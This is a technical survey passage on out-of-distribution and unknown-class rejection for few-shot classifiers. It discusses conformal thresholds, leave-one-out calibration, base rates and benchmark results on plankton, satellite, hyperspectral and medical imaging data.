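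W-GFN needs as few as four examples per class. A language model writes several short descriptions of the query and of the class it might belong to, and a second model learns which label should follow a description. For each class, the method records how the two models' probabilities differ on examples from *other* classes. It accepts a query into a class only if the query departs strongly from that pattern, and rejects the query if no class meets this test. On complex datasets, a 3-billion-parameter model using W-GFN reached at least 80% of the performance of a 70-billion-parameter model.

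The anonymous labels simulate a setting where a scientist's classes have unfamiliar names, such as "cell type 7". CLIP's text prototypes would be useless there, so the classifier would have to rely entirely on the labelled images.

*Beyond Retraining*, a 2025 paper on filtering out unknown classes, tested the large general-purpose model GPT-4o by giving it an image and a list of categories and asking whether the main object belonged to any of them. With 25 known classes of everyday objects, GPT-4o did about as well as the paper's own CLIP-based method. With 65 flower classes or 100 classes of clip art, it did much worse than that method. The tests with longer lists also used different kinds of images, so the length of the lists may not have caused the gap. These results may not hold for the best models of late 2026, which are much stronger than GPT-4o and the small language models.

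### How far pretraining solves the problem

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan made the best early case that large-scale pretraining is enough to detect near unknowns. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on all of CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. With CIFAR-10 as the unknowns, the model reached an AUROC of 96%, up from a previous best of 85%. The researchers also did a slightly easier version of the task themselves, without a model, and scored about 96%.

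They then gave the model a few labelled images from the unknown classes, a method they call few-shot outlier exposure. A simple classifier learns the known and unknown classes together and scores each image by the total probability it assigns to the known classes. One image from each of the ten unknown classes raised AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the figures were 88.7% and 95.7%.

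Class names alone can also help. CLIP had an AUROC of 69.5% when Fort and colleagues gave it only the CIFAR-100 class names, and 94.7% when they added the ten CIFAR-10 names as alternatives. In all these tests, the extra examples or names belonged to the same classes as the unknowns. The results are therefore relevant to a user who keeps meeting the same kinds of debris, but they don't show that examples or names from some unknown classes help detect others.

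Fort and colleagues had less encouraging results on bacterial DNA. The known classes were ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unknown classes were sixty kinds discovered after 2016. Each input was a 250-letter fragment of DNA. Pretraining a transformer on unlabelled fragments raised AUROC from 65% to 77%, and adding ten labelled fragments from each unknown class raised it to 86%. The network identified the ten known kinds with 90% accuracy. Fort and colleagues report that 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from unknown classes, so an AUROC of 77% would leave many errors.

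The DNA model was small and was pretrained on narrower data than CLIP, so a larger one might do better. But the satellite results show that wide pretraining isn't enough, and DINOv2's frozen features also separated far unknowns almost perfectly while failing on near ones. Large-scale pretraining seems to have made far unknowns fairly easy to detect among everyday photographs, and to have helped considerably with near unknowns of common kinds. I know of no result here that shows the same for kinds of data that are rare on the internet.

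Contamination, the presence of test classes in the pretraining data, makes the successes harder to interpret. Miyai and colleagues define an unknown class as one missing from the user's list, even if it appeared in pretraining. By that definition, a Great Pyrenees is unknown to a classifier for Dalmatians, although CLIP's training data probably included thousands of captioned pictures of the breed. To reject it, the model has to distinguish a breed it has probably learned from the classes on the list. Rejecting an undescribed species is a different task, because the model can't have learned a name for it and may lack features that capture its distinctive traits.

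The CIFAR result has the same complication, because ImageNet-21k contains labelled airplanes, cats and trucks, so the encoder had learned the "unknown" classes before the test. Fort and colleagues also tested a transformer pretrained without labels. Its AUROC was 88.8%, compared with 93.1% for a transformer that was pretrained with labels and had about the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. The overlap in classes may explain some of that gap, though labels could also improve an encoder in other ways.

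Ma and colleagues keep the names of the unknown classes out of the vocabulary they use for prompt training. This prevents one kind of leak, but it can't remove what CLIP learned earlier, and OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so outsiders can't check whether they include those classes. The DNA benchmark avoids much of this problem by splitting the classes by date of discovery. A similar test for images would use species or objects that became known only after the model's training data was collected.

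## Setting a rejection threshold from a handful of labels

After choosing an encoder and a score, a biologist still has to decide how unfamiliar a query must look before the classifier rejects it. AUROC doesn't help set this threshold, because it averages over all possible thresholds. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, but researchers set it using test queries labelled as belonging to known classes, and the biologist hasn't labelled their own queries. The biologist also has no labelled unknowns with which to measure how many a threshold would let through.

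Two scores with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the threshold actually used. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested nine confidence scores on medical image questions answered by five general-purpose vision-language models. On one benchmark, two of the scores had nearly equal AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones (62.7% and 62.5%). But with a guaranteed error rate below 20%, a user could accept only 2.1% of answers using the first score, compared with 7.1% using the second. A strict threshold accepts only the most confident answers, which contribute little to AUROC.

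*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* proposes a metric, the area under the threshold curve, that penalizes detectors whose scores for known and unknown inputs lie close together. A wide gap makes the exact threshold less critical. The metric is useful for comparing detectors, but computing it requires labelled unknowns, so it can't set the threshold for a new task.

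### Why support examples look too familiar

The obvious approach is to score the support examples and choose a threshold that accepts nearly all of them. With few shots this fails badly, because each example helped to make the prototype it is compared with. In the round-cloud model, with 512 features, unit noise and five shots, the mean squared distances to the prototype are:

Support example: 512 × (1 − 1/5) ≈ 410

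New known query: 512 × (1 + 1/5) ≈ 614

Each support example makes up a fifth of its class prototype, so it tends to lie closer to the prototype than a new query from the same class does. The largest distance among 25 support examples would typically be about 460, which is four standard deviations below the mean for new queries from known classes. A threshold set there would reject practically every query. In a one-shot task, the prototype is the support example, so the distance is zero.

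Leaving one example out largely fixes this. The user removes a support example, averages the other four from its class, measures the distance from the removed example to that average, and repeats this for all 25 examples. The mean distance is now 512 × (1 + 1/4) = 640, slightly more than the 614 for new queries because a prototype made from four examples is noisier than one made from five.

The remaining error makes the threshold too lenient. A threshold that accepts 95% of the leave-one-out distances accepts about 99% of new queries from known classes and, with the wider gap between classes (Δ = 64), 74% of queries from unknown classes. Multiplying the threshold by 1.2/1.25 = 0.96 corrects this and lowers the shares to 95% and 49%. The same factor works for Gaussian classes of any shape, but not if the encoder scales all feature vectors to the same length.

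*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) describes another way to avoid the mismatch. Its "plus" version measures the query and the removed example against the same reduced model, so both distances would have a mean of 640 here. None of these methods works with one shot, because removing the only example leaves the class without a prototype.

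### Conformal p-values and their limits

Conformal methods use held-out scores to set a threshold with a stated rate of false rejections. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a query with n known examples that played no part in building the score:

p = (1 + number of held-out examples at least as unfamiliar as the query) / (n + 1)

If the query is known and comes from the same source as the held-out examples, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Rejecting queries with p ≤ 5% therefore rejects at most 5% of known queries on average. This bound holds for any encoder and any score, however poor, but it doesn't limit how many unknown queries the classifier accepts.

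With 25 held-out scores, a query's p-value can't be lower than 1/26, or 3.8%. A 5% rule then rejects only queries that score as more unfamiliar than all 25 examples, and a 1% rule never rejects anything, since it needs at least 99 scores. Setting a separate threshold for each class raises the minimum further, to 1/6, or about 17%, when each class has five scores.

The guarantee is also an average over many calibration sets, and a user has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that users with an "unlucky" set may get far more false rejections than they asked for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) gives the distribution of the true false-rejection rate, which is Beta(1, 25) for 25 independent scores and a 5% rule. The rate averages 3.8%, but it exceeds 5% for 28% of users and 10% for 7%. These figures are approximate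 for leave-one-out scores, which are not quite independent. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 5%, a user who rejects everything above the highest score needs 59 held-out examples, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

Large batches raise a further problem. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) recommends controlling the share of false alarms among rejected inputs, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values of m queries, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the k queries with the smallest p-values. In the paper's demonstration, with 1,000 calibration examples and α = 20%, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies. With 25 calibration scores, 10,000 queries and α = 10%, however, the procedure rejects nothing unless at least 3,847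 queries share the lowest possible p-value.

### Conformal methods for few labels

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021) cites earlier advice to calibrate on at least a few hundred examples, and uses information from other tasks to make up for having fewer. This seems risky for a new kind of data, since OOD-MAML's threshold, which also came from training tasks, rejected far too many known queries from new classes. Park, Cohen and Simeone (2022), in *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction*, also learn from other tasks, but their guarantee holds for each new task separately. Their method uses the other tasks only to make its answers more precise, so if those tasks are a poor match for the new one, the answers should be less precise but the guarantee should still hold.

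Most of these methods produce prediction sets, which are lists of classes that contain the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set can be empty if no class fits well enough. Rejecting queries with empty sets would give a valid rejector, because an empty set misses the right class, which happens for at most 10% of known queries.

*CAOS* (Waldron, 2026) gives a proof for leave-one-out calibration. The method scores a candidate label by adding up its mismatch with the three labelled examples that support it best. Removing an example from the pool can only increase this sum or leave it unchanged, so the leave-one-out scores are never too small and the threshold is never too strict. The same argument works for a rejector that adds up the distances to a query's three nearest labelled examples. It doesn't work for prototypes, because removing an example from an average can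 increase or decrease a query's distance to that average.

Tuning a model on the support set and then calibrating on the same images recreates the problem of the 410 and the 614. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, found this in nine medical tasks using tissue slides, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. With 16 images per class, tuning raised accuracy by 16.9 points, but the prediction sets missed the right class more often than they should.

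Their solution treats the query as one more training example. For each possible class, they give the query that label, refit the classifier on all the images and check whether the query fits about as well as the others. With the correct label, the query is treated just like the support images. This restored the average coverage and gave sets nearly 27% smaller than those of the untuned model. Refitting for every query and class would normally be slow, but a shortcut formula for the classifier cut the time per image on one 16-class task from 2.8 seconds to 30 milliseconds.

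Another solution is to adapt without labels, using the calibration images and queries together. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, did this with a variant of the transductive method TIM. Coverage was 89.8% against a target of 90%, and the average prediction set shrank from 4.0 classes to 3.3. Both studies tested only images from known classes, so neither shows how often an unknown would get an empty set. This matters because TIM rewards confident predictions even for unknown queries.

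### What happens when the queries change

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the known queries would not change the probability of the data. Training-to-task shift does not violate this assumption. An ImageNet encoder may represent aircraft poorly, but it represents the calibration examples and the known queries equally poorly, so the rate of false rejections stays at the level the user set. However, the detector accepts more unknown queries. For example, MinDist has an AUROC of 59.4% on aircraft. If its scores for known and unknown queries are roughly normal with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of known queries also accepts about 90% of unknown ones.

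Support-to-query shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose a new camera moves the features of every query by a squared distance of 64 in a direction unrelated to class. Known queries then have the same distribution of distances that unknown queries with Δ = 64 had before the shift. The threshold that accepted 95% of known queries now accepts 49%, and the change cannot be detected from the support set.

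Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, measured this effect on 32 tasks. In each task, a classifier trained on some kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, had to classify another kind, such as cartoons. They set each threshold to accept 95% of validation images of the kinds seen in training. The median share of new images accepted ranged from 19% to 94%, depending on the dataset and the score. These classifiers had ample training data, so small support sets can't explain the spread.

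A change in class proportions can also break exchangeability. Few-shot support sets usually contain the same number of images per class, while real queries may come mostly from one class whose images vary a lot. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues give this as one reason coverage missed its target on some of their datasets, even without tuning. Another is that the test images came from different patients.

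If the user knows exactly how the distribution has changed, weighting can restore the guarantee. Let w(x) be how many times likelier an input x is among the new known queries than among the calibration examples. *ConfHit* (2026) gives a formula, due to Jin and Candès, that amounts to

p = [w(query) + total weight of examples at least as unfamiliar] / [w(query) + total weight of all examples]

If a query has a weight of 10 and the 25 calibration examples have a weight of 1 each, the smallest possible p-value is 10/35, or about 29%, so the query can never be rejected at the 5% level. If the old camera could never have produced such an image, the ratio is undefined.

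*Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes this approach as feasible when people select the reference data by known characteristics. A user with five images per class and a new camera can hardly estimate w and would do better to label a few images from that camera.

### The effect of base rates

Even an accurate 95% threshold doesn't determine how many of the accepted inputs are unknown, because that also depends on how common unknowns are. In the example with Δ = 64, the threshold accepts 95% of known queries and about 50% of unknown ones. If unknowns make up a share u of the data, their share of the accepted inputs is

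0.5u / [0.5u + 0.95(1 − u)]

| Unknowns among all queries | Unknowns among accepted queries | Known queries among rejected ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 47% |
| 60% | 44% | 6% |
| 80% | 68% | 2% |

The same detector, with an AUROC of 87%, gives fairly clean results when unknowns make up 10% of the data and nearly useless ones when they make up 60%. The higher proportions are realistic in some sciences, as with the bacterial DNA samples described earlier. When unknowns are rare, few of them are accepted, but nearly all the rejected inputs are false alarms, which matters to someone searching those inputs for new species.

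If 60% of queries are unknown and the user wants unknowns to make up no more than 5% of accepted queries, a detector that accepts 95% of known queries can accept at most 3.3% of unknown ones. In the round-cloud model, this requires an AUROC of about 99%. To meet the 5% limit with the present detector, the user would have to tighten the threshold until it rejected more than 80% of known queries.

The user usually doesn't know u either, but the share of queries that the classifier accepts puts a lower limit on it. If a threshold that accepts 95% of known queries accepts 68% of the batch, known queries can make up at most 68/95 of the batch, so at least 28% are unknown. This limit can be far too low, since the classifier would also accept 68% in the 60% row of the table, where u is 60%. Checking a random sample of accepted queries by hand is more informative. If 22 out of 50 are unknown, the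 threshold is too lenient, whatever its guarantee for known queries.

### Rejecting probable errors instead of new classes

Many users care less about whether an input is new than about whether its label is right. Selective classification is the study of classifiers that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) identify three sources of error: ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, inputs from unknown classes, and known classes whose appearance has changed. They argue that detecting unknown classes is too narrow a goal for users who want reliable labels. If a classifier is 80% accurate on queries from known classes, one in five of its accepted answers is still wrong after a perfect detector removes every query from an unknown class. A detector might also reject altered images that the classifier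 labels correctly.

Liang and colleagues compared scores by the error rate among accepted answers. The table gives the average error over all thresholds that accept no more than the most confident 10% of inputs. The ImageNet test mixes in photographs of unknown classes, and the wildlife test adds new camera locations but no new species. The margin is the difference between the two largest logits.

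| Score | ImageNet with unknown classes | Wildlife with new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Largest softmax probability | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Energy | 27.3% | 36.1% |

Energy, a standard detection score, does very badly here. One likely reason is that it combines the evidence for all the known classes, so an image that strongly resembles two of them looks familiar even though the classifier can't tell which is right.

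The margin is less promising for few-shot classifiers than it looks in the table. If the logits are negative distances to prototypes, the known query at (1,0) in the earlier two-dimensional example has a margin of 2, and the unknown at (−10,0) has a margin of 4. Like the softmax, the margin can therefore score a far unknown as more confident than a known query. Liang and colleagues also evaluated only the ranking and left the choice of threshold to future work.

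Müller and colleagues use detection scores to estimate where a classifier is competent. On wildlife cameras in new places, a nearest-neighbour threshold accepted 37% of the images and raised accuracy by 32 points, which left it 8 points below the accuracy on familiar data. A softmax threshold accepted 85% but raised accuracy by only 4 points. When up to 25% of the test images were unknown, rejection helped more with scores based on features than with scores based on logits. They also learned thresholds aimed at a chosen accuracy. With ViM, a feature-based score, these thresholds reached the original accuracy on most datasets but accepted few images, and on some datasets they failed to reach it.

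Guaranteeing a limit on errors can require more labels than a few-shot task provides. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 led to more than 20% errors in 12 of the 28 cases where any answers were accepted. A threshold chosen to meet the 20% limit on the labelled data exceeded it on new questions in 14 of 36 cases, whereas one with a statistical safety margin did so in one of 20. But their procedure for setting that margin needs at least 30 accepted answers with labels, and the support set of a five-way, five-shot task has only 25 examples. No method could guarantee an error rate below 5%, even with thousands of labels.

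They also asked whether to use labels to improve the score or to set the threshold. With 1,000 labelled questions about radiology images, using half to retrain the score raised the share of answers a user could safely accept from 6.8% to 37.6%, pooled over the five models. But for one model with 500 labels, retraining lowered the share from 48.7% to 5.1%, because the original score was already good and too few labels remained to set the threshold.

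Selective classification suits someone who wants an accurate count of known species, can send doubtful images to an expert, and hardly cares why an image was rejected. Someone looking for undescribed species needs novelty detection, since reviewing blurred or ambiguous pictures of common animals would waste the expert's time. Jaziri and colleagues point out that the right response also depends on the reason for rejection, because a corrupted image may only need cleaning up while a new class may call for retraining.

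## Studies on scientific data: plankton, satellite images, pathology and spectra

Few-shot classifiers appeal to scientists because automated instruments can produce images of larvae or tissue faster than specialists can label them. Unknown classes are common in such data because nobody has a complete list of what will drift past an underwater camera. The instruments also differ from ordinary cameras. An infrared microscope, for example, measures how strongly tissue absorbs light at wavelengths that ordinary photographs don't record.

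The 2021 tests by Kvinge and colleagues included no scientific measurements, but other groups have since tested the rejection of unknown inputs on such data. Most of these groups had full training sets, so their results show how hard unknown inputs are to reject even when labels are plentiful. A classifier with five examples per class would probably do worse.

### Plankton, bubbles and debris

Jellyfish blooms can clog the cooling systems of nuclear power plants, which is a practical reason to monitor plankton in Daya Bay, on China's southern coast. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) used a public collection of images from the bay with 92 categories. They treated 54 common or ecologically important kinds of plankton as known, 26 rarer or less important kinds as near unknowns, and the remaining 12 categories, which include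 bubbles, body fragments and particles, as far unknowns. They also used seven ordinary image collections, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, as far unknowns.

The bubbles and fragments are "far" from the known plankton only in what they depict, since the same camera took both sets of images. This makes them a better test than the digits. Han and colleagues point out that earlier plankton studies often took their unknowns from collections with different imaging conditions, so a detector could succeed by responding to the conditions rather than the organism.

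They trained nine networks from scratch on the known classes and applied 22 rejection scores to each. The networks were about 95% accurate on known plankton. ViM was clearly the best score, especially on far unknowns. It combines the energy score with the length of the part of the feature vector outside the training data's main directions of variation. Its success with far unknowns fits Yang and colleagues' finding that unknown inputs usually had more feature length outside the class subspace than known ones.

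For each score, Han and colleagues report the best result over the nine networks. A user without labelled unknowns couldn't tell which network was best, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The classifiers were not few-shot, but Han and colleagues mention an earlier plankton study by Teigen and others that tested few-shot learning and the detection of new classes with a network trained to compare images.

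Adding rejection to a plankton classifier can also reduce its accuracy on known species. Kareinen, Skytta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* that earlier open-set methods were notably less accurate than classifiers that assume every image belongs to a known class. They tested three methods on one zooplankton and one phytoplankton collection, and stress the importance of choosing the rejection threshold well because plankton species differ subtly. The choice is even harder with raw data, where noise images vastly outnumber the valuable plankton images.

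### Satellite images: a new class or a new place

A land-use model trained in one region will meet both unfamiliar kinds of land and familiar kinds that look different. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, proposed a detector called TARDIS that learns from unlabelled images collected where the model will be used. It works in four steps:

1. Run training images and new images through the trained network, and record the activations at one layer.
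2. Group all the images into small clusters, with about three images in each on average.
3. Label a new image provisionally as known if training images make up at least a set share of its cluster, and otherwise as unknown. The researchers searched for this share between 1% and 20%, so in a cluster of three a single training image is enough.
4. Train a simple linear classifier on these provisional labels, and use it to judge later images.

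The researchers ran 17 tests. In ten of them, they trained a network on nine of the ten land-use classes in EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 labelled satellite images, and used the tenth class as the unknown. In the other seven, the classes stayed the same but the place, the time or the type of natural disaster changed. They also trained the linear classifier with true labels, to see how much the provisional ones cost. These are some of the AUROC figures:

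| What the new images show | TARDIS | With true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sea or lake, as a new class | 100% | 100% |
| Forest, as a new class | 97% | 99% |
| River, as a new class | 81% | 87% |
| Highway, as a new class | 56% | 63% |
| Eastern Europe, after training on Western Europe | 89% | 91% |
| Floods in the US Midwest, after training on floods in Nepal | 100% | 100% |

Even a classifier trained on correctly labelled highway images could hardly distinguish them from the known classes, so most of the failure on highways comes from the network's features, as it did for cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' study.

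The tests were easy for TARDIS in one respect, because all the new images were unknowns. Labelling every new image as unknown would have been correct, so the clustering step could only introduce errors. Real collections mix known and unknown images, and CoLOR's experiments showed that on such a mix, a classifier trained to separate new images from old ones can learn some difference other than the one between known and unknown.

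It is also unclear whether TARDIS beats simpler detectors. Ekim and colleagues report an average AUROC on the ten new classes of 95% for TARDIS and 90% for the largest softmax probability. But their ten individual results for TARDIS average only 87.5%, and even the classifier with true labels averages 91%.

TARDIS responds to a change of place at least as strongly as to a new class, and its output doesn't indicate which occurred. This may be useful for warning that a map is unreliable, but it is less useful for finding unfamiliar land types, because the method may flag a forest in Eastern Europe even though forest is a familiar type. TARDIS is not a few-shot method, since it needs a fully trained network and a substantial number of new images.

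### Hyperspectral images with five labelled pixels per class

Pereira, dos Santos and Najman (2026), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Hyperspectral Pixel-Wise Classification with Spatial Aware Label Propagation*, tested few-shot classification on hyperspectral remote-sensing images, in which each pixel records brightness at around 200 wavelengths. The user labels 5, 10 or 15 pixels of each known class. The method, FOSSeL, then assigns every other pixel to a known class or marks it as unknown.

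FOSSeL avoids training-to-task shift by training its encoder on the same scene that it will classify, without labels. Training takes pairs of overlapping patches from the scene and makes their features similar, while other terms in the loss keep the features varied. The encoder then stays frozen. Next, the method divides the scene into between 1,000 and 5,000 small regions of similar neighbouring pixels and spreads the labels from region to region. The researchers tried three ways of doing this:

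- CSProp finds the shortest path from each region to a labelled one, where a step between regions with dissimilar features counts as long. It copies the label at the end of the path, but rejects the region if the path is longer than the average for the scene.
- SimProp repeatedly replaces each region's class probabilities with an average over the adjacent regions. It rejects a region if its highest final probability is below a threshold.
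- KNNProp does the same, but averages over the regions with the most similar features, wherever they are in the scene.

CSProp's rule needs no tuning, but some paths are always longer than average, so the method will reject part of a scene even when it contains no unknowns.

The test used three aerial scenes: farmland in Indiana (Indian Pines), the land around the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and the Salinas Valley in California. Pereira and colleagues hid three or four classes in each. At Salinas, the hidden classes were lettuces of four different ages. Their main measure is the H-score,

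H = 2·aₖ·aᵤ / (aₖ + aᵤ)

where aₖ is the share of known pixels with the right label and aᵤ is the share of unknown pixels that the method rejects. The table compares the best version of FOSSeL with the best of four rivals that train their networks on the labelled pixels.

| Scene | FOSSeL, 5 labels | Best rival, 5 labels | FOSSeL, 15 labels | Best rival, 15 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Pines | 59.9% | 65.0% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
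| Kennedy Space Center | 91.0% | 55.3% | 91.6% | 60.3% |
| Salinas | 86.7% | 69.9% | 94.2% | 74.8% |

These are good results for so few labels. The learned features seem to matter, since a simpler method that compared raw spectra detected no unknown pixels at Kennedy Space Center. More labels did not always improve rejection. For CACL, one of the four competing methods, going from 5 to 15 labels at Salinas raised accuracy on known pixels from 84% to 95% but lowered the H-score from 61% to 56%.

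The H-score can also rank a method first that few users would choose. The accuracy figures imply that unknown pixels make up only about 1% of the Indian Pines test. With 15 labels per class, SimProp rejected about 94% of the unknown pixels but labelled only 65% of the known ones correctly, while CACL rejected roughly half of the unknown pixels and labelled 91% of the known ones correctly. SimProp has the higher H-score, but someone making a crop map would surely prefer CACL.

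The thresholds are a more serious problem. Pereira and colleagues compared values on the same three scenes, with the hidden classes revealed, before setting the threshold for SimProp and KNNProp to 0.6 for 5 or 10 labels per class and 0.7 for 15. At 0.4, KNNProp's H-score fell towards zero in several tests. The best version of FOSSeL also varied by scene. With 10 labels per class at Salinas, KNNProp scored 85% and SimProp 67%. A user with five labelled pixels per class and no labelled unknowns could not have chosen the threshold or the version this way.

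The labelled pixels and the queries also come from the same image, often from the same field, so there is no support-to-query shift. FOSSeL's results suggest that few-shot rejection can work when neither kind of shift is present, but they don't show how well it would work on next year's image of the same farmland.

### Medical images and the choice of layer

Relatives of CLIP such as UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP were trained on medical images and their captions. Like CLIP, they can reject images outside the known classes using only short text descriptions of those classes. The usual score, MCM, uses features from the last layer of the image encoder. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, computed it at every layer and found that early layers worked best for tissue slides and middle layers for brain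 scans. Their explanation is that changes in tissue show up mainly as texture, which early layers capture, while brain scans differ in their larger anatomy.

A user without labelled unknowns still has to find the right layers. An earlier method chooses the layers on which the scores of known images are most concentrated, measured by the entropy of a histogram. Rai and colleagues found that changing the number of histogram bins could shift the AUROC on brain scans by up to 19.3 points, so their version of the method averages over five histograms. On tissue slides, it reached 97.4% for far unknowns but only 54.6% for near ones, which came from other tumour types, species and scanners.

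On brain scans it scored close to 100% for both. But the known images were MRI scans and the "near" unknowns were CT scans. Detecting a scan from a different type of machine is much easier than detecting an unfamiliar disease in scans from the same machine.

*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) found that concentrated scores on known images are only weakly related to good detection of out-of-distribution images. Its method selects a layer only if it contributes information that the layers already chosen lack. It keeps the similarity between each chosen layer and each description, adds 32 numbers that summarise the image features, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from the known images. The table shows AUROC with UniMedCLIP. "Visual distance" is a Mahalanobis distance on image features alone.

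| Known images and unknowns | MCM | Entropy-based layers | Visual distance | CLASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue; other tumours, species and scanners | 47.3% | 54.6% | 80.5% | 87.5% |
| Chest X-rays; findings not among the known ones | 54.2% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| Chest X-rays; children's X-rays | 78.4% | 88.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Chest X-rays; everyday photographs | 84.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
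| Healthy brain MRI; brain MRI with tumours | 38.9% | 15.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% |

The X-ray rows test changes in patient age and new findings separately, whereas the tissue row mixes new findings with changes of scanner or species. CLASP detects children's X-rays almost perfectly, even though pneumonia is the same disease in children and adults. It detects new findings poorly, and has to reject 88% of the known X-rays to catch 95% of them. Much of its success on tissue may therefore come from detecting changes of scanner or species. The perfect score on brain tumours may also reflect differences in how hospitals made or processed the scans, because the healthy and tumour scans come from different collections.

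The best set of layers also depended on the unknowns. On the tissue slides, adding layers improved detection until the gains levelled off, and CLASP selected three. Fewer layers worked better for new findings on chest X-rays, where CLASP selected two. Text similarities alone scored slightly higher than the full method on tissue (88.0%), as did image features alone on new X-ray findings (66.5%). With BioMedCLIP, plain visual distance scored higher than CLASP on tissue (73.0% against 70.6%).

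Ordinary classifiers with full training sets have the same difficulty. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compared 22 detectors with their own, PRISM. The medical images were tissue slides, endoscopic videos and brain scans, and the industrial ones included photographs of almonds and wheat. Some of the average AUROC figures were:

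| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Energy | 70.1% | 55.1% | 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.0% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| ViM | 85.2% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| MDSEns | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

Scores based on a classifier's outputs did worst on medical images. On the endoscopic videos, the energy score reached 32.9%, which means it usually ranked unknown images as more familiar than known ones. ViM, the best score for plankton, reached 64.5% on the same videos.

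MDSEns computes a Mahalanobis distance at several layers and uses examples of unknown images to learn how to weight the distances. It is excellent on medical images, but the weights don't transfer, and they vary with the unknown images used to learn them. They were largest for early layers on tissue, middle layers on endoscopy and late layers on ordinary photographs. Two different sets of unknown images for ImageNet also led to different weights.

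PRISM joins the features of layers from across the network into one vector and finds the 512 directions in which the known images vary most. Its score multiplies a Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them. On medical images, the outside part alone did slightly better than the product (95.7%), but on ImageNet it reached only 76.4%, while the distance alone reached 89.9%. Using both parts seems sensible when nobody knows what the unknown images will look like.

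*DBMF* (Yue, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialised detector that treated healthy endoscopic images as known and images of disease or treatment as unknown. The detector combined a score based on text descriptions with a Mahalanobis distance. AUROC was 94.6% on the simpler of two collections, which had three known classes, and 85.8% on the other, which had 11. On the harder collection, a threshold that accepted 95% of the healthy images also accepted 51.9% of the disease or treatment images as healthy, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

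None of these medical detectors is few-shot. Yue and colleagues trained on 80% of the healthy images, or 2,400 images for the simpler collection. The detectors of Rai and colleagues and of Islam and colleagues need no class labels, but they need a set of known images for choosing layers. CLASP used 1,815 tissue images and 848 brain scans for this.

### Infrared pathology: richer data, worse results

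A standard network may not use the extra information in richer measurements, even though that information ought to make classes easier to separate. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues scanned sections of prostate tissue at ten infrared wavelengths, where absorption depends on the tissue's proteins, fats and other molecules. They then stained the same sections with the usual pathology dyes and photographed them in colour. With both kinds of image, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to tell tumour from other tissue, and repeated this over 15 random splits of the patients.

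On new patients, the infrared network was 76.4% accurate and the network for stained slides 83.9%. Their AUROCs, here for separating tumour from other tissue, were 83.0% and 90.8%. The infrared images contained enough information for higher accuracy, since a classifier reached 83.2% accuracy when trained on imitation stained slides that another network had made from them.

To find out what the networks relied on, Oh and colleagues retrained them on images with spatial detail removed. In the extreme case, they replaced each image with its average colour or spectrum. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained slides but by less than half a point on infrared images. The infrared network behaved almost like a classifier of single spectra, and it was particularly bad at finding tumours that filled only a small part of the image.

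Their explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. The average spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the infrared training images correctly, so the network had little need to learn about shape. The colour of a stained slide is much less informative, so the network has to learn edges and textures. Compressing the infrared images from ten channels to three lowered accuracy further, so the extra channels were not the cause.

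If an encoder responds only to the average spectrum, it will give nearly the same features to a known tissue type and a new one that has a familiar spectrum but an unfamiliar structure. No rejection score computed from those features could separate the two. This resembles domain-sensitivity collapse, except that here the network discards detail relevant to the task.

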